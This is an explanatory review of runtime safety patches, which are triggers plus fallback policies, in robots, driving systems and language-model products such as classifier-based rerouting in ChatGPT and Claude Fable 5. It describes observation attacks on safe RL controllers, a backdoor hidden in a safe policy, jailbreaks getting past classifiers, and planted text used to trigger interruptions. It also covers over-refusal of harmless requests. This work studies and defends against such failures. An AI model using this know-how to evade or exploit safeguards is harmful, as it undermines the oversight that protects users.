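Checking at every step almost eliminated violations, but the robot under the strict check barely moved. The limits conflicted with the task from the start, as about 78% of the training states broke at least one of them. The patches almost doubled the return but left the robot breaking a limit in four out of five steps. Of the two strict options, the graded check, which lowers the reward gradually instead of cutting it to zero, did better on both measures. Malomgré and Simoens call these results exploratory because most runs had completed only about half of the planned training.

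In a second, less extreme test, eight simulated robots had to pass each other in narrow corridors. Without enforcement, each robot averaged 1.90 collisions. The patches reduced this to 0.27 and the strict check to 0.21, while the patched robots got about a fifth more of their task done. When Malomgré and Simoens adjusted both methods to allow 0.90 collisions per robot, the patches scored 3.83 on the task and the strict check 3.03. A graded check scored 3.63, so most of the difference came from the harshness of the penalty rather than the timing of the check.

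Speed is the other argument for preparing corrections in advance. Looking up 800 stored patches took 0.4 milliseconds on one processor core. A network that locates people's limbs in a camera image took almost six seconds, which is far too long to run between two decisions. But the experiments used only quick rules, so they didn't test this advantage.

Malomgré and Simoens also found that results could depend on the computer. They ran 832 experiments twice with identical code and random seeds, and 443 gave different results. One experiment always produced 1.60 collisions per robot on one type of processor and 2.00 on another, because tiny rounding differences grew as the robots interacted. Anyone who measures a repair rate by running the same scenarios before and after a patch should use the same type of processor for both runs.

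### Overriding a human pilot

A patch can also override a human controller. Ahmed and Begum demonstrated this with an operator who steered their robot arm by remote control. When the operator moved the arm out of its safe region, the patch locked the remote control and steered the arm back.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System also takes control from F-16 pilots, and unlike the other patches it has a record in service. It uses pure substitution, replacing the pilot's commands with its own whatever the pilot is doing with the controls. In the 2016 rescue, the student was unconscious and could not have pulled up, and the aircraft was falling fast enough to hit the ground in less than nine seconds.

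This makes the rescue unusually convincing for a single case. In most incidents, nobody can rerun the flight without the patch, so a recorded rescue may involve a pilot who was about to pull up anyway. Calculating a repair rate requires the number of crashes the system failed to prevent as well as the number of rescues. To judge the system's drawbacks, the air force would need to know how often it interrupts pilots who are flying low on purpose.

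The manoeuvre also protects the aircraft only temporarily. Somebody still has to fly it home after it pulls up, so the patch saves an unconscious pilot only if the pilot wakes up. Retraining is not an alternative, because training cannot enable a person to fly while unconscious.

### Safety gained and performance lost

The next table compares the tests of patches to a finished policy. A failure means an unfinished task for the robot arms and an accident for the car.

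| Patch | Failures without patch | Failures with patch | Failures after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Exploration, simulated arm | 13% | 21% | Not tested |
| MORTAR, simulated arm | 13% | 11% | Not tested |
| TAIL-Safe, physical arm | 75–80% | 0% | Not tested |
| Recoverability policy editing, simulated car | 14% | 8% | 43% |

The size of the improvement depends a lot on the test. Ahmed and Begum tested their patch on the same kinds of displacement they had trained it on, and their original policy had plenty of room to improve. The policies in Wang and colleagues' standard tests already succeeded 97% of the time. Guan and Li's test, the hardest of the three, covered many kinds of traffic situations, and their patch removed 43% of the unsafe scenarios.

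The arm experiments can't show a trade-off between safety and the task, because they define safety as finishing the task. A patch that kept the arm from hitting a person but made it drop the candy would count as a failure. The driving test separates safety from the task, and the patch reduced performance very little there. The four-legged robot lost much more under the strict check, with a return 93% lower than under the unpatched reward.

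Only Guan and Li compared their patch with retraining, and the patch performed much better. In the driving experiment by Zhou and colleagues, however, the fully repaired policy was faster on the icy roundabout and stayed closer to the middle of its lane than the original policy with its safety controller. The results probably differ because Zhou and colleagues trained their policy to stay close to its original behaviour, while the retrained policy in the nuPlan test was trained only on its failures. A fair comparison would require training the nuPlan policy in the same way and counting the results across all 1,708 scenarios again.

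## Conditions under which a patch fails

The case for patching rests on five premises about what happens when a deployed agent gets into danger:

1. The cost covers the harm that could occur.
2. The trigger fires while the agent is still in a recoverable state.
3. The safe policy works from that state.
4. The safe policy's action takes effect in the environment.
5. Control returns to the task policy in a state that it can handle.

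If all five premises hold, the agent avoids the harm and goes on with its task. Suppose each premise holds in 95% of dangerous situations. If the failures are independent, all five hold in only 77%. The share could be anywhere from 75%, if no two premises fail together, to 95%, if all five always fail together. An operator therefore can't tell how well the whole patch will work by testing its parts separately.

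Two of the cases below involve robotaxis in San Francisco, one run by Cruise and the other by Waymo. The cars ran complete driving systems with their own fallbacks, and neither case was an experiment on a reinforcement learning patch. The incidents show how a fallback can go wrong in traffic, but they can't be used to estimate how often patches fail.

### Harm that the cost leaves out

A risk critic learns about danger only through the cost, so it gives no warning of harms that the cost function leaves out. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested one controller in the MetaDrive driving simulator, with a cost of 1 for each step above 10 km/h and 0 otherwise. A collision ended the episode but added no cost.

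Suppose two cars each speed in 1% of their steps. One drives all 1,001 steps of an episode and incurs a cost of about 10. The other hits a wall after 100 steps and incurs a cost of 1. A critic fitted to this cost would predict a lower cost for the car that crashes, and a safe policy trained with that critic could learn to crash early.

Fan and colleagues avoided this problem by recording collisions separately, but a similar effect appeared in one of their drone tasks. As they allowed larger errors in the drone's readings, the share of steps that broke the safety rule rose from 9% to 26%. The share of runs that ended early rose from 4% to 94%, and the shorter runs kept the total cost down. In a later test on a physical robot, they counted every step remaining after the robot left the track as a violation, so ending a run early no longer lowered the cost.

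Most omissions are harder to spot. Guan and Li's patched car accelerated towards a red light without breaking any rule in their definition of safety. In the robot example, the cost function counts only contact with the wall. Full braking might throw a crate off the robot or cause a forklift to hit the robot from behind, and the patch would still have a perfect safety score.

People usually respond by adding each newly identified hazard to the cost function. This works for hazards people can name, and a patch requires fairly little retraining, since only the critic and the safe policy have to be updated. But each new constraint leaves the safe policy fewer options. If the crate stays on only when the robot brakes at 0.5 m/s² or less, the trigger has to fire 4.2 m from the wall instead of 2.2 m. If a forklift is following too closely for the robot to brake at all, the patch should have acted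 before the forklift got that close.

Another approach is to infer the constraints from recordings of safe behaviour, which may reflect rules that nobody wrote down. But much of what the recorded people or agents never did is harmless, so an action's absence from the recordings doesn't show that it is unsafe. The inference can also fail entirely. In one of Fan and colleagues' car tasks, where violations were very rare, it didn't work with the controllers' own recordings, although recordings of a different controller gave a usable result.

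### A trigger that reacts too late

Even when the cost function accounts for the harm, the trigger can fire too late if its threshold is badly set or the system fails to recognise what is happening. On 2 October 2023, the driver of a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The investigation report that Cruise (2024) filed with a state regulator includes an analysis by Exponent, an engineering firm Cruise had hired.

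Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided hitting the woman by braking at least 0.78 seconds before contact, when she had just landed 6.6 m in front of it. The car sent its braking command 0.25 seconds before contact and hit her at 8.3 m/s (18.6 mph). By that calculation, the state was still recoverable when she landed, but the trigger fired about half a second too late. Exponent added that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too.

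Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, argues that the car had earlier warning, because almost five seconds before the impact its predictions were consistent with a collision between the pedestrian and the Nissan. The software checked whether either would cross the car's path, but not whether they would hit each other. Exponent concludes in its summary that the car might have hit her even if it had reacted to the first collision. This seems inconsistent with Exponent's calculation, because the first collision came 2.9 seconds before the second.

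A risk critic could fail in the same way. If its training data contain only dangers that develop from the agent's own movements, they include no examples of one road user knocking another into the agent's path.

### False readings that mislead the whole patch

If the task policy, the trigger and the safe policy share a sensor, one false reading can cause errors in all three. Researchers have studied false readings mainly in single controllers trained under a cost limit, without a separate trigger or safe policy.

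Liu and colleagues showed in 2022 why controllers trained to stay within a cost limit are vulnerable. If riskier behaviour earns more reward, the best policy within the limit uses all of it, so a small error can push the policy over. In one test, a simulated car earned rewards for driving fast, but had to stay between two boundaries and under a speed limit. Without interference, its average cost was 0.16 per episode. When an attacker slightly altered its readings to raise its reward, the cost rose to 184 and the reward rose from 561 to 625, so an operator who watched only the reward would have thought the car was doing better.

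A patch has a similar weakness if its trigger lets the task policy go right up to the last recoverable state.

Fan and colleagues tested a more restricted attacker, who knew the controller only from recordings of safe behaviour and could not try out attacks on it in advance. The table gives the average cost per episode with the largest errors in their main comparison. These errors were up to 0.05 in each reading for the drone flying in a circle, 0.20 for the other drone and car tasks, and 0.007 in MetaDrive. Each step adds at most 1 to the cost.

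| Task | Steps in a full episode | Cost without attack | Cost under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car driving in a circle | 300 | 1.14 | 124.80 |
| Car driving straight | 300 | 0.10 | 256.62 |
| Drone flying in a circle | 300 | 0.16 | 54.82 |
| Drone flying straight | 300 | 0.00 | 256.14 |
| Car in MetaDrive | 1,001 | 0.01 | 11.93 |

In the two straight-line tasks, the controllers went from almost no violations to breaking a rule in at least 85% of steps when attacked. In MetaDrive, the reward fell by only 4%, so it gave little sign of an attack. Fan and colleagues make the same point about the drone flying straight, but that example is weaker because the reward fell from 1,137 in normal operation to at most 964 under attack, a drop an operator might have noticed.

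Ordinary sensor noise can also do harm. Random errors of up to 0.10 in each reading raised the average cost from below 1 to between 12 and 129 in the four car and drone tasks. For the drone flying straight, random errors of that size did more damage than the attack. The attack was clearly worse on a small physical robot, which it drove off an indoor track in 17 of 19 runs. Random errors of the same size did so in none of five runs.

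The MetaDrive controller comes closest to a patched agent, because a speed filter processed the network's output before the car acted on it. Fan and colleagues treat the filter as part of the controller that receives the false readings. The filter did not prevent the extra speeding, but they report no test without it, so its effect is unknown.

### Defences against false readings

Fan and colleagues also attacked controllers that Liu and colleagues had trained to resist false readings. One approach, adversarial training, exposes the controller to false readings while it learns. Another penalizes the controller when a small change in the readings causes a large change in its actions. The table gives the average cost under attack with errors of up to 0.10.

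| Training | Car, circle | Drone, circle | Drone, straight |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 96.8 | 43.2 | 65.6 |
| With random errors | 71.9 | 46.7 | 259.2 |
| With an attacker that raises the cost | 65.1 | 43.2 | 108.2 |
| With a penalty for changed actions (best version) | 0.8 | 9.9 | 0.0 |

The penalty worked far better than adversarial training, which made the drone more vulnerable in straight flight than it was with no defence. But the penalty also cut the drone's reward in normal operation from 1,137 to 553.

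Liu and colleagues found the opposite. In their version of the circling task for the car, adversarial training cut the cost under a cost-raising attack to 1.4, while the penalty left it at 91. This is likely partly because they tested adversarial training with the kinds of attacker they had used to train it. The shared adversary in Shefin and colleagues' experiment created the same problem. The size of the errors may also matter. Liu and colleagues trained and tested with errors of up to 0.05 for cars and 0.025 for drones, so the results in the table probably involve errors two to four times as large as those in training. Fan and colleagues also tested only one trained controller for each defence and task. Neither study therefore shows which defence is better.

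Both defences change a policy's weights, so an operator can't apply them to a frozen task policy, but a developer could apply them to the safe policy. The loss of reward should matter less there because the safe policy has no task to perform, though neither study tested this.

A margin for error helps even without a special defence. Fan and colleagues attacked cars that were trained by a different method and drove more slowly on the straight course. These cars earned 721 to 794 points, compared with 853 for the faster car, and had no violations with errors of up to 0.10. With errors of up to 0.20, their cost was 29 to 68, compared with 257 for the faster car.

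The best protection against a single false reading is a second, independent sensor for the trigger. Suppose each of two distance sensors misses the wall on 1% of approaches, and the trigger fires if either detects it. If the failures are independent, both sensors miss the wall on 0.01% of approaches. But if dust blocks both sensors on 0.2% of approaches, the patch fails at least 20 times as often. Two different types of sensor, such as a laser and a bumper switch, are less likely to fail together, although a bumper switch detects the wall too late for a fast robot. A second sensor also adds false alarms.

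A patch can also fail if the safe policy relies on inaccurate readings. Full braking is the same at any distance from the wall, so a false distance reading can delay it but can't change it. A learned policy that steers around obstacles may steer into one if its readings are wrong, which is a good reason to keep the final fallback policy simple.

### When the fallback does the harm

After hitting the pedestrian, the Cruise car stopped with her underneath it. About a twentieth of a second later, it started to pull over, dragging her about 6 m (20 feet) at up to 3.4 m/s.

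Exponent traced this to two errors. The pedestrian was too close to the car for its laser sensors to detect her properly, so the collision software relied on inaccurate tracking data and concluded that the impact was on the car's side. The planned response to a side impact was to stop in the outermost lane rather than make an emergency stop. The car was already in that lane, but a mistake in its map made it keep driving. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed.

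The industry calls a stop at the roadside, among other stops, a minimal risk condition. Koopman points out that the term only means a stable stop and doesn't guarantee that the risk is minimal. Pulling over protects a broken-down car from traffic, but it was the wrong manoeuvre with a person under the car. A patch with several safe manoeuvres can fail in the same way if it chooses between them using the same data that was inadequate to prevent the accident.

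The car stopped because one wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction. This check did not depend on detecting the pedestrian. Without it, according to Koopman, the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

This is good evidence for monitors that use different kinds of information. It also shows their limits, because the wheel check took effect four seconds after the car started to pull over, and the car needed another three seconds to stop.

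Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed permission from remote staff before moving again. The staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over.

Developers can correct a bad fallback once they know about it. Cruise says it updated the software and filed a voluntary recall in November 2023. One update can fix a whole fleet, but every car has the same flaw until then. In this case, the flaw came to light only after a serious injury.

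### A safe policy with a backdoor

The safer policy may also be dangerous because somebody has tampered with it. *PNAct* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) showed that agents trained under a cost limit can carry a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a cue chosen by an attacker. In its scenario, the victim pays somebody else to train a policy or downloads a trained one.

The simulated robots had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards, with a cost limit of 25 per episode. One robot averaged a cost of 23 in normal conditions and 46 when the backdoor's cue was present. Its reward also rose, from 16 to 22, so checking for a drop in performance would not have revealed the backdoor.

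By Guo and colleagues' criteria, the backdoor worked and stayed hidden in 40 of 45 combinations of robot, training method and attack setting. The criteria are lenient, because an attack counts as successful if the average cost is above 25 and higher than normal. One successful attack had an average cost of 25.25, with a standard error of about 3. But many other increases were too large to be due to chance.

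A patch can fail if the safe policy has a backdoor, because nothing checks that policy's actions before the machine carries them out. An attacker could make the trigger fire, for example by stepping in front of a robot, then show the cue that activates the backdoor and cause an accident that the unpatched robot would have avoided. A backdoor in the task policy is much less dangerous with a patch in place. The trigger checks the proposed action regardless of why the policy chose it, so it can reject a dangerous one even if nobody knows the backdoor exists.

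This risk matters more when developers reuse a safe policy that somebody else trained, because they have to trust whoever trained it. Such reuse is one of the main attractions of a separate safe policy. Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal a backdoor. If the cue appears by chance in one episode in a million, a developer who runs 3,000 test episodes has a 0.3% chance of encountering it. Guo and colleagues say that existing defences deal with backdoors that reduce the reward, and that none addresses those that increase the cost.

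The most practical defence is again a simple safe policy. A few lines of braking code have no learned weights that could hide a backdoor, and another engineer can read them. Where the task needs a learned safe policy, the developer can train it in-house or also check its actions with a simple rule. In practice the rule will catch only obvious errors, such as accelerating towards a nearby wall, because a rule that could reliably judge every action would make much of the learned trigger unnecessary.

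### Many agents falling back at once

A safe action may have no effect if an attacker controls the motors. It may also depend on something outside the agent, such as a free stretch of road or an answer from a human operator. Such an action can work for one agent but fail when hundreds need the same road or operator at once.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation before crossing. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The outage also caused a spike in requests, and the backlog delayed some responses and added to the congestion.

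Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo paused its service, directed the cars to pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves.

The requests were a precaution from Waymo's early deployment, and the company says they had worked in smaller outages. That experience could be a poor guide to larger ones. Suppose each of 500 cars needs help 1% of the time. On average, five need it at once, and if their problems are independent, the chance that more than 20 do is less than one in a million. A team that can help 20 cars at a time is almost always large enough for independent problems, but not for a power cut, which gives hundreds of cars the same problem at once.

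A queue then builds quickly. If staff can answer 10 requests a minute and the cars send 15, 300 requests are waiting after an hour, and the next car has to wait 30 minutes. Waiting cars may also block each other. According to a comment from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were blocking others, and freeing them in the right order may be difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

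Waymo doesn't say how many requests its cars sent or how many cars got stuck, so the 7,000 crossings don't give a failure rate. It planned to give the cars more information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. That should help in the next power cut, but a flood or a failure of the mobile network could cause a similar surge in requests.

The Cruise car should have waited for a human before moving, while some of the Waymo cars waited too long, so a developer has to decide, for each kind of danger, what the agent should do if no human answers. It should stay where it is after a collision, but it could follow the four-way stop rule at a dark traffic light after a short wait. The developer also has to simulate many agents falling back in the same area, because testing one agent at a time won't show whether these defaults work for a fleet.

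### Unfamiliar states after a handover

A policy learns from the states it encounters in training, which depend largely on its own actions. For example, a task policy that learned to slow down 5 m from every wall has had almost no training at 10 cm. If an attack drives the robot towards a wall and the safe policy stops it at 10 cm, the task policy has to continue from there. Its network will still output an action, but its training gives little reason to expect a good one.

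When the task policy resumes control, the robot may be in an unfamiliar position. A walking robot, for example, may regain its balance with its legs in a position that never occurs in its normal gait. A task policy with a recurrent network also carries a summary of its recent past. After 20 steps under the safe policy, that summary may be out of date or may describe a sequence of movements that never occurred in training.

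The experiments on patches described so far don't isolate this effect, but some show how badly a policy can perform in unfamiliar states. Ahmed and Begum's unpatched robot arm, for example, failed in most trials with displaced objects. The Cruise accident shows a related problem in a complete driving system. The emergency stop left the car in a situation its sensors and software could not interpret correctly, and the car's next move made the injury worse.

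The trigger determines whether unfamiliar states threaten safety or only the task. If the risk estimates are accurate, Goodall and Belardinelli's guarantee still applies, so a task policy that chooses poor actions in those states could waste time or end in deadlock but would not cause more violations than the limit allows.

A learned critic may not be accurate enough in states that are unfamiliar to the task policy, because they can be unfamiliar to both. Shefin and colleagues fitted their critic to the task policy's behaviour, so states that the agent reaches only through the safe policy may be missing from the data. In those states, the task policy is more likely to make a mistake and the critic is less likely to detect it.

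An average over all trips can hide the problem. Suppose that the robot fails on 1% of trips without a handover and on 20% of trips with one, and that 5% of trips include a handover. The overall failure rate is

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.95%,

which looks acceptable for many tasks, although about half of the failures come from that 5% of trips. To find them, developers can save every state in which the safe policy returned control, start the task policy from each one, and compare the results with its usual performance.

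One remedy is to return control only in states that the task policy can handle. Guan and Li's patch attempts this by waiting until the car seems to be back in the feasible set, but their totals don't separate out the remaining accidents that happened after control had returned. A simpler test would measure how unfamiliar a state is, for example by how much several copies of a policy disagree, but that signal was a poor warning of danger in Ahmed and Begum's tests.

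The other remedy is to retrain the task policy later, starting some of its training episodes from the saved states. Retraining deals with the cause, and Zhou and colleagues' repaired driving policies show that records of interventions can be useful training data. But retraining requires access to the policy's weights, and it can damage behaviour that worked, as it did when Guan and Li retrained their driving policy only on its failures.

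Even if the retraining avoids that damage, the new task policy will behave differently and may reach different states, so a critic fitted to the old policy may no longer be accurate. The developer then has to refit the critic and test the handovers again before relying on the patch.

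## The same method in language models

Some chatbots now use this kind of handover. When a request looks dangerous, the product passes it to a different model and leaves the first model's weights unchanged.

### A language model as a policy

A language model reads a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats. For a prompt x and a reply made of tokens y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on, the probability of the whole reply is

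π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x, y₁) · π(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) · …

Each factor comes from the same policy π. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second network learns which replies people prefer and supplies the reward, usually for a complete reply.

| Part | Robot and wall | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| State | Speed and distance | The conversation so far, including any files or web pages |
| Action | Acceleration | The next token, or a whole reply or command |
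| Trigger | Stopping-distance check | A classifier that reads requests and replies |
| Safe policy | Full braking | A refusal or another model |

A single token is rarely harmful, so the trigger has to evaluate longer passages. If the model can use tools, for example to edit files or run programs, the natural action to check is a complete tool call.

### Steering a frozen model with a learned prefix

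*Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) uses "patch" differently, to mean 50 learned vectors placed in front of every prompt. A language model turns each token into a vector before processing it, and the learned vectors enter the model alongside these token vectors but don't correspond to any words. The prefix adds 0.2 million parameters to Llama-2-7B, which has about 7 billion, an increase of 0.003%.

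The prefix has to make the frozen model behave like a safer reference model. Ideally, training would minimise the KL divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities, but many companies don't reveal those probabilities. Arif and colleagues' method needs only the reference model's text:

1. Start the prefix from the vectors of a short written instruction to respond safely.
2. Adjust the prefix until the frozen model gives high probability to the reference model's replies.
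3. Pair a safe reply from the reference model with an unsafe one from the frozen model, and discard pairs in which the difference is small or the "safe" reply is still unsafe.
4. Adjust the prefix again to favour the safe reply in each pair.

The last step uses direct preference optimisation, which minimises

−log σ(β r),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and β is 0.1. The quantity r measures how much the prefix has raised the log probability of the safe reply, minus how much it has raised that of the unsafe one. At first r is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If the prefix makes the safe reply ten times as likely and the unsafe one a tenth as likely, r is 4.6 and the loss falls to 0.49.

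The model's weights stay fixed, but the prefix needs training, which took about 1.7 GPU-hours on 1,079 examples. Training also requires access to the frozen model's internals to calculate the adjustments. Once trained, the prefix works without a trigger or a second model. It affects every reply, including harmless ones, and nothing checks the result.

### What the prefix changed

To measure toxicity, Arif and colleagues used prompts known to provoke offensive text and generated 25 continuations of each. The table gives the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation.

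| Model | Without prefix | With prefix | Safer reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 99.2% | 12.5% | 46.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 98.3% | 45.8% | 35.8% |
| Aya-23-8B | 96.7% | 12.5% | 16.7% |

A written instruction to generate safe responses only reduced these rates to 83–90%. Two of the patched models did better than their reference models, probably because the preferred reply in each pair was the least toxic of 25 attempts.

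The size of the effect is uncertain. Arif and colleagues report 12.5% for Llama-2 with a toxicity prefix in one test and 43% in another, although both tests used 25 continuations per prompt. They don't explain the difference.

In the tests on gender bias, the share of sentences containing a gendered word fell from about 30% to 1% or less. But this measure counts every "he" or "she" as bias, even when the word is accurate. In the largest model, the imbalance between male and female words in the next-token probabilities fell only from 0.45 to 0.43, compared with 0.14 in the reference model. The printed examples also show a problem that the scores don't measure. Given one prompt about a friend who likes grey and another about a friend who likes collecting, the patched model described both friends in the same words, as social, outgoing and fond of travel.

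The results look best on harmful requests. Arif and colleagues sent 320 harmful requests to each of three models that they had made overly compliant. Without the prefix, 68 to 70% of the replies were unsafe, and with it none were. Three jailbreaking methods (ways of wording a request to get past a model's safeguards) succeeded every time without the prefix and never with it.

However, a model that refused every request would get the same perfect scores. Arif and colleagues trained this prefix on refusals and do not report testing whether the patched models still answer harmless questions. They also report perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is according to another language model. Each patched model's perplexity matches its reference's to four decimal places, although the printed replies differ in wording. At least some of these figures are probably copying errors.

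They did test general knowledge with the toxicity prefix, using multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. Llama-2 and Llama-3 lost less than one percentage point, but Aya-23 fell from 49.4% to 44.0%. In one breakdown by subject, its score on computer security fell from 66% to 52%. The prefix also made the continuations in the toxicity test less fluent, as measured by perplexity. Llama-3's perplexity rose the most, from 8.0 to 14.4.

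Prefixes for different harms don't combine well. Averaging a toxicity prefix and a bias prefix made all the test prompts produce toxic text again. Training one prefix on toxicity, then bias, then harmful requests left 85% of prompts producing toxic text, and using three prefixes in a row left 93%. New training can therefore undo old training in the prefix, even when the model's weights stay fixed.

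### Handing requests to another model

Deployed products come closer to the patches for robots because they substitute one model for another. In 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that ChatGPT would pass conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, such as GPT-5-thinking, whichever model the user had chosen. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and OpenAI reported that they followed its safety guidelines more consistently.

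Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, described the tests of this system in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. Sensitive and emotional topics in general triggered a switch, each switch was temporary and applied to individual messages, and ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. OpenAI later began switching to GPT-5 Instant, a faster model, according to TMCnet's *GPT-5 Instant Expands Support for Sensitive Conversations*. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how often this router switches unnecessarily or how much the switches help.

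For hacking, the danger is that the first model is too capable, so a weaker model takes over. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes classifiers that look for suspicious activity on GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model released in February 2026, and send it to the older GPT-5.2. Users can see the switch in their logs and in a notice, although at first only a test version of one program displayed the notice. They can regain access to the newer model by verifying their identity.

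OpenAI expected the rerouting to affect a "very small portion of traffic" but gave no percentage. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) describes dozens of false alarms reported by users. These reports show that ordinary programming can set off the trigger, but calculating a false alarm rate would also require the number of requests.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a similar system, which hands flagged requests to another model. Its classifiers are smaller AI systems that check the request, the reply and everything else the model reads, including files and search results. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the model that takes over depends on the topic. Opus 5 currently answers flagged biology requests, and Opus 4.8 answers flagged hacking requests. Users of Anthropic's apps see a notice, and each reply carries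 the name of the model that wrote it. Developers who build on the model have to turn on the fallback themselves. Otherwise, they receive a refusal when a request is flagged.

Anthropic didn't tell users about every intervention at first. WinBuzzer (2026) reports that the company apologised two days after the launch and made its safeguards on developing other advanced language models visible too. A hidden safeguard makes it harder for an attacker to find the trigger's limits, but a user who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the model failed or the safeguard intervened.

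ChatGPT can return control to the original model at the next message, while Anthropic's apps stay on the fallback model until the user changes it. If the flagged request is still in the conversation, the trigger may fire again as soon as the user switches back. The robot that keeps returning to the same wall is stuck in a similar loop, but the user can get out by editing the request.

### What the published figures show

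Anthropic has published more numbers than OpenAI, but none is a false alarm rate. At launch, Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. If far fewer sessions were malicious than were flagged, most flagged sessions were harmless, as with the robot's false alarms.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless. This "safety margin" works like braking half a metre early to allow for an inaccurate sensor. After researchers at Amazon found a way around the safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flagged more harmless programming requests, but Anthropic didn't say how many more.

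In August, an improved classifier reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). If the new classifier catches every dangerous request the old one caught, at least 85% of the old biology fallbacks were unnecessary. But Anthropic reports only that the new version still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research, so some of the reduction could come from dangerous requests it misses.

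Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) adds a September figure of roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users. None of these figures is a repair rate. Measuring one would require sending the same harmful requests to the system with and without the fallback and judging the answers.

### Refusal as a safe action

A language model can refuse any request before it has written a word, whereas a robot moving at 2 m/s needs 2 m to stop. In that sense, every conversation starts in a recoverable state. The safe policy can also be as simple as a fixed refusal, which needs no training and can't contain a backdoor.

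Refusing can harm a person in acute distress who needs an answer, which is a good reason to hand that conversation to a more careful model instead of ending it. Passing a request to a weaker model helps only if that model can't do the same damage. In the case Amazon's researchers reported, Fable 5 had written code to exploit a software flaw. Anthropic found that at least eight other models could produce the same demonstration, including Opus 4.8, which takes over flagged hacking requests. Switching to Opus 4.8 would have made little difference unless its own safeguards had stopped it.

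### Why harm is harder to define

Harm from a language model's answer is harder to detect than a robot touching a wall, which a simulator can record. It depends on who reads the answer and what they do later, usually outside the conversation. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. Its developers isolated toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash, so a request for help with such work could come from a pharmacologist or from someone planning to poison a person.

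A classifier relies mainly on the text of a conversation, and a malicious user can describe a dangerous task as ordinary research. More training data won't fully solve this, because people can use the same words for different purposes. The companies therefore also use evidence from outside the conversation, such as a verified identity, much as a robot's designers might add a second sensor. An attacker could still steal or misuse a verified account.

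### Text that the user has already read

Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* instructs developers to discard a partial answer after a refusal, but many apps display a reply while the model is still writing it. If the classifier detects the danger only halfway through, the user has already read the first half.

With the automatic fallback on, the second model continues from partial text that it might never have written itself, much as a safe policy may have to take over a robot in an unfamiliar position. If the developer waits for the complete reply before displaying anything, Anthropic's system drops the flagged part and the second model starts over. This is safer but slower. At 50 tokens a second, the user would wait 20 seconds for a 1,000-token reply.

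### Tasks left half done

Stopping is riskier when the model is using tools. Suppose an agent is moving a company's customer records to a new database and has deleted half of the old ones. It then opens a file that mentions malware, and the classifier fires. A refusal at that point leaves the company with two incomplete databases. Because the classifier also checks files and web pages, an attacker might cause the interruption by planting suspicious text in them.

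A fallback model may finish the job, but it receives the text of the interrupted reply without the first model's reasoning. If the classifier interrupted a tool call, the command may be cut off, and *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) tells developers to remove the partial command. When several agents share a task, only the one that received the refusal changes models. If the fallback model is overloaded, the agent gets a refusal, so a surge of flagged requests could stop many agents at once, as the power cut stopped Waymo's cars.

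OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* advises developers to check each sensitive tool call before it runs, ask a human about unclear ones, and block the call if no review is available. These checks prevent forbidden commands, but they don't show whether the agent can safely stop after a permitted one. For example, deleting a company's old records may be a legitimate step but still harm the company if the next step never happens.

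Developers can reduce this risk by having the agent work on a copy and replace the original only at the end. An interruption before that point leaves the original intact. This works for files and databases, but not for emails or payments, which the agent can't take back.
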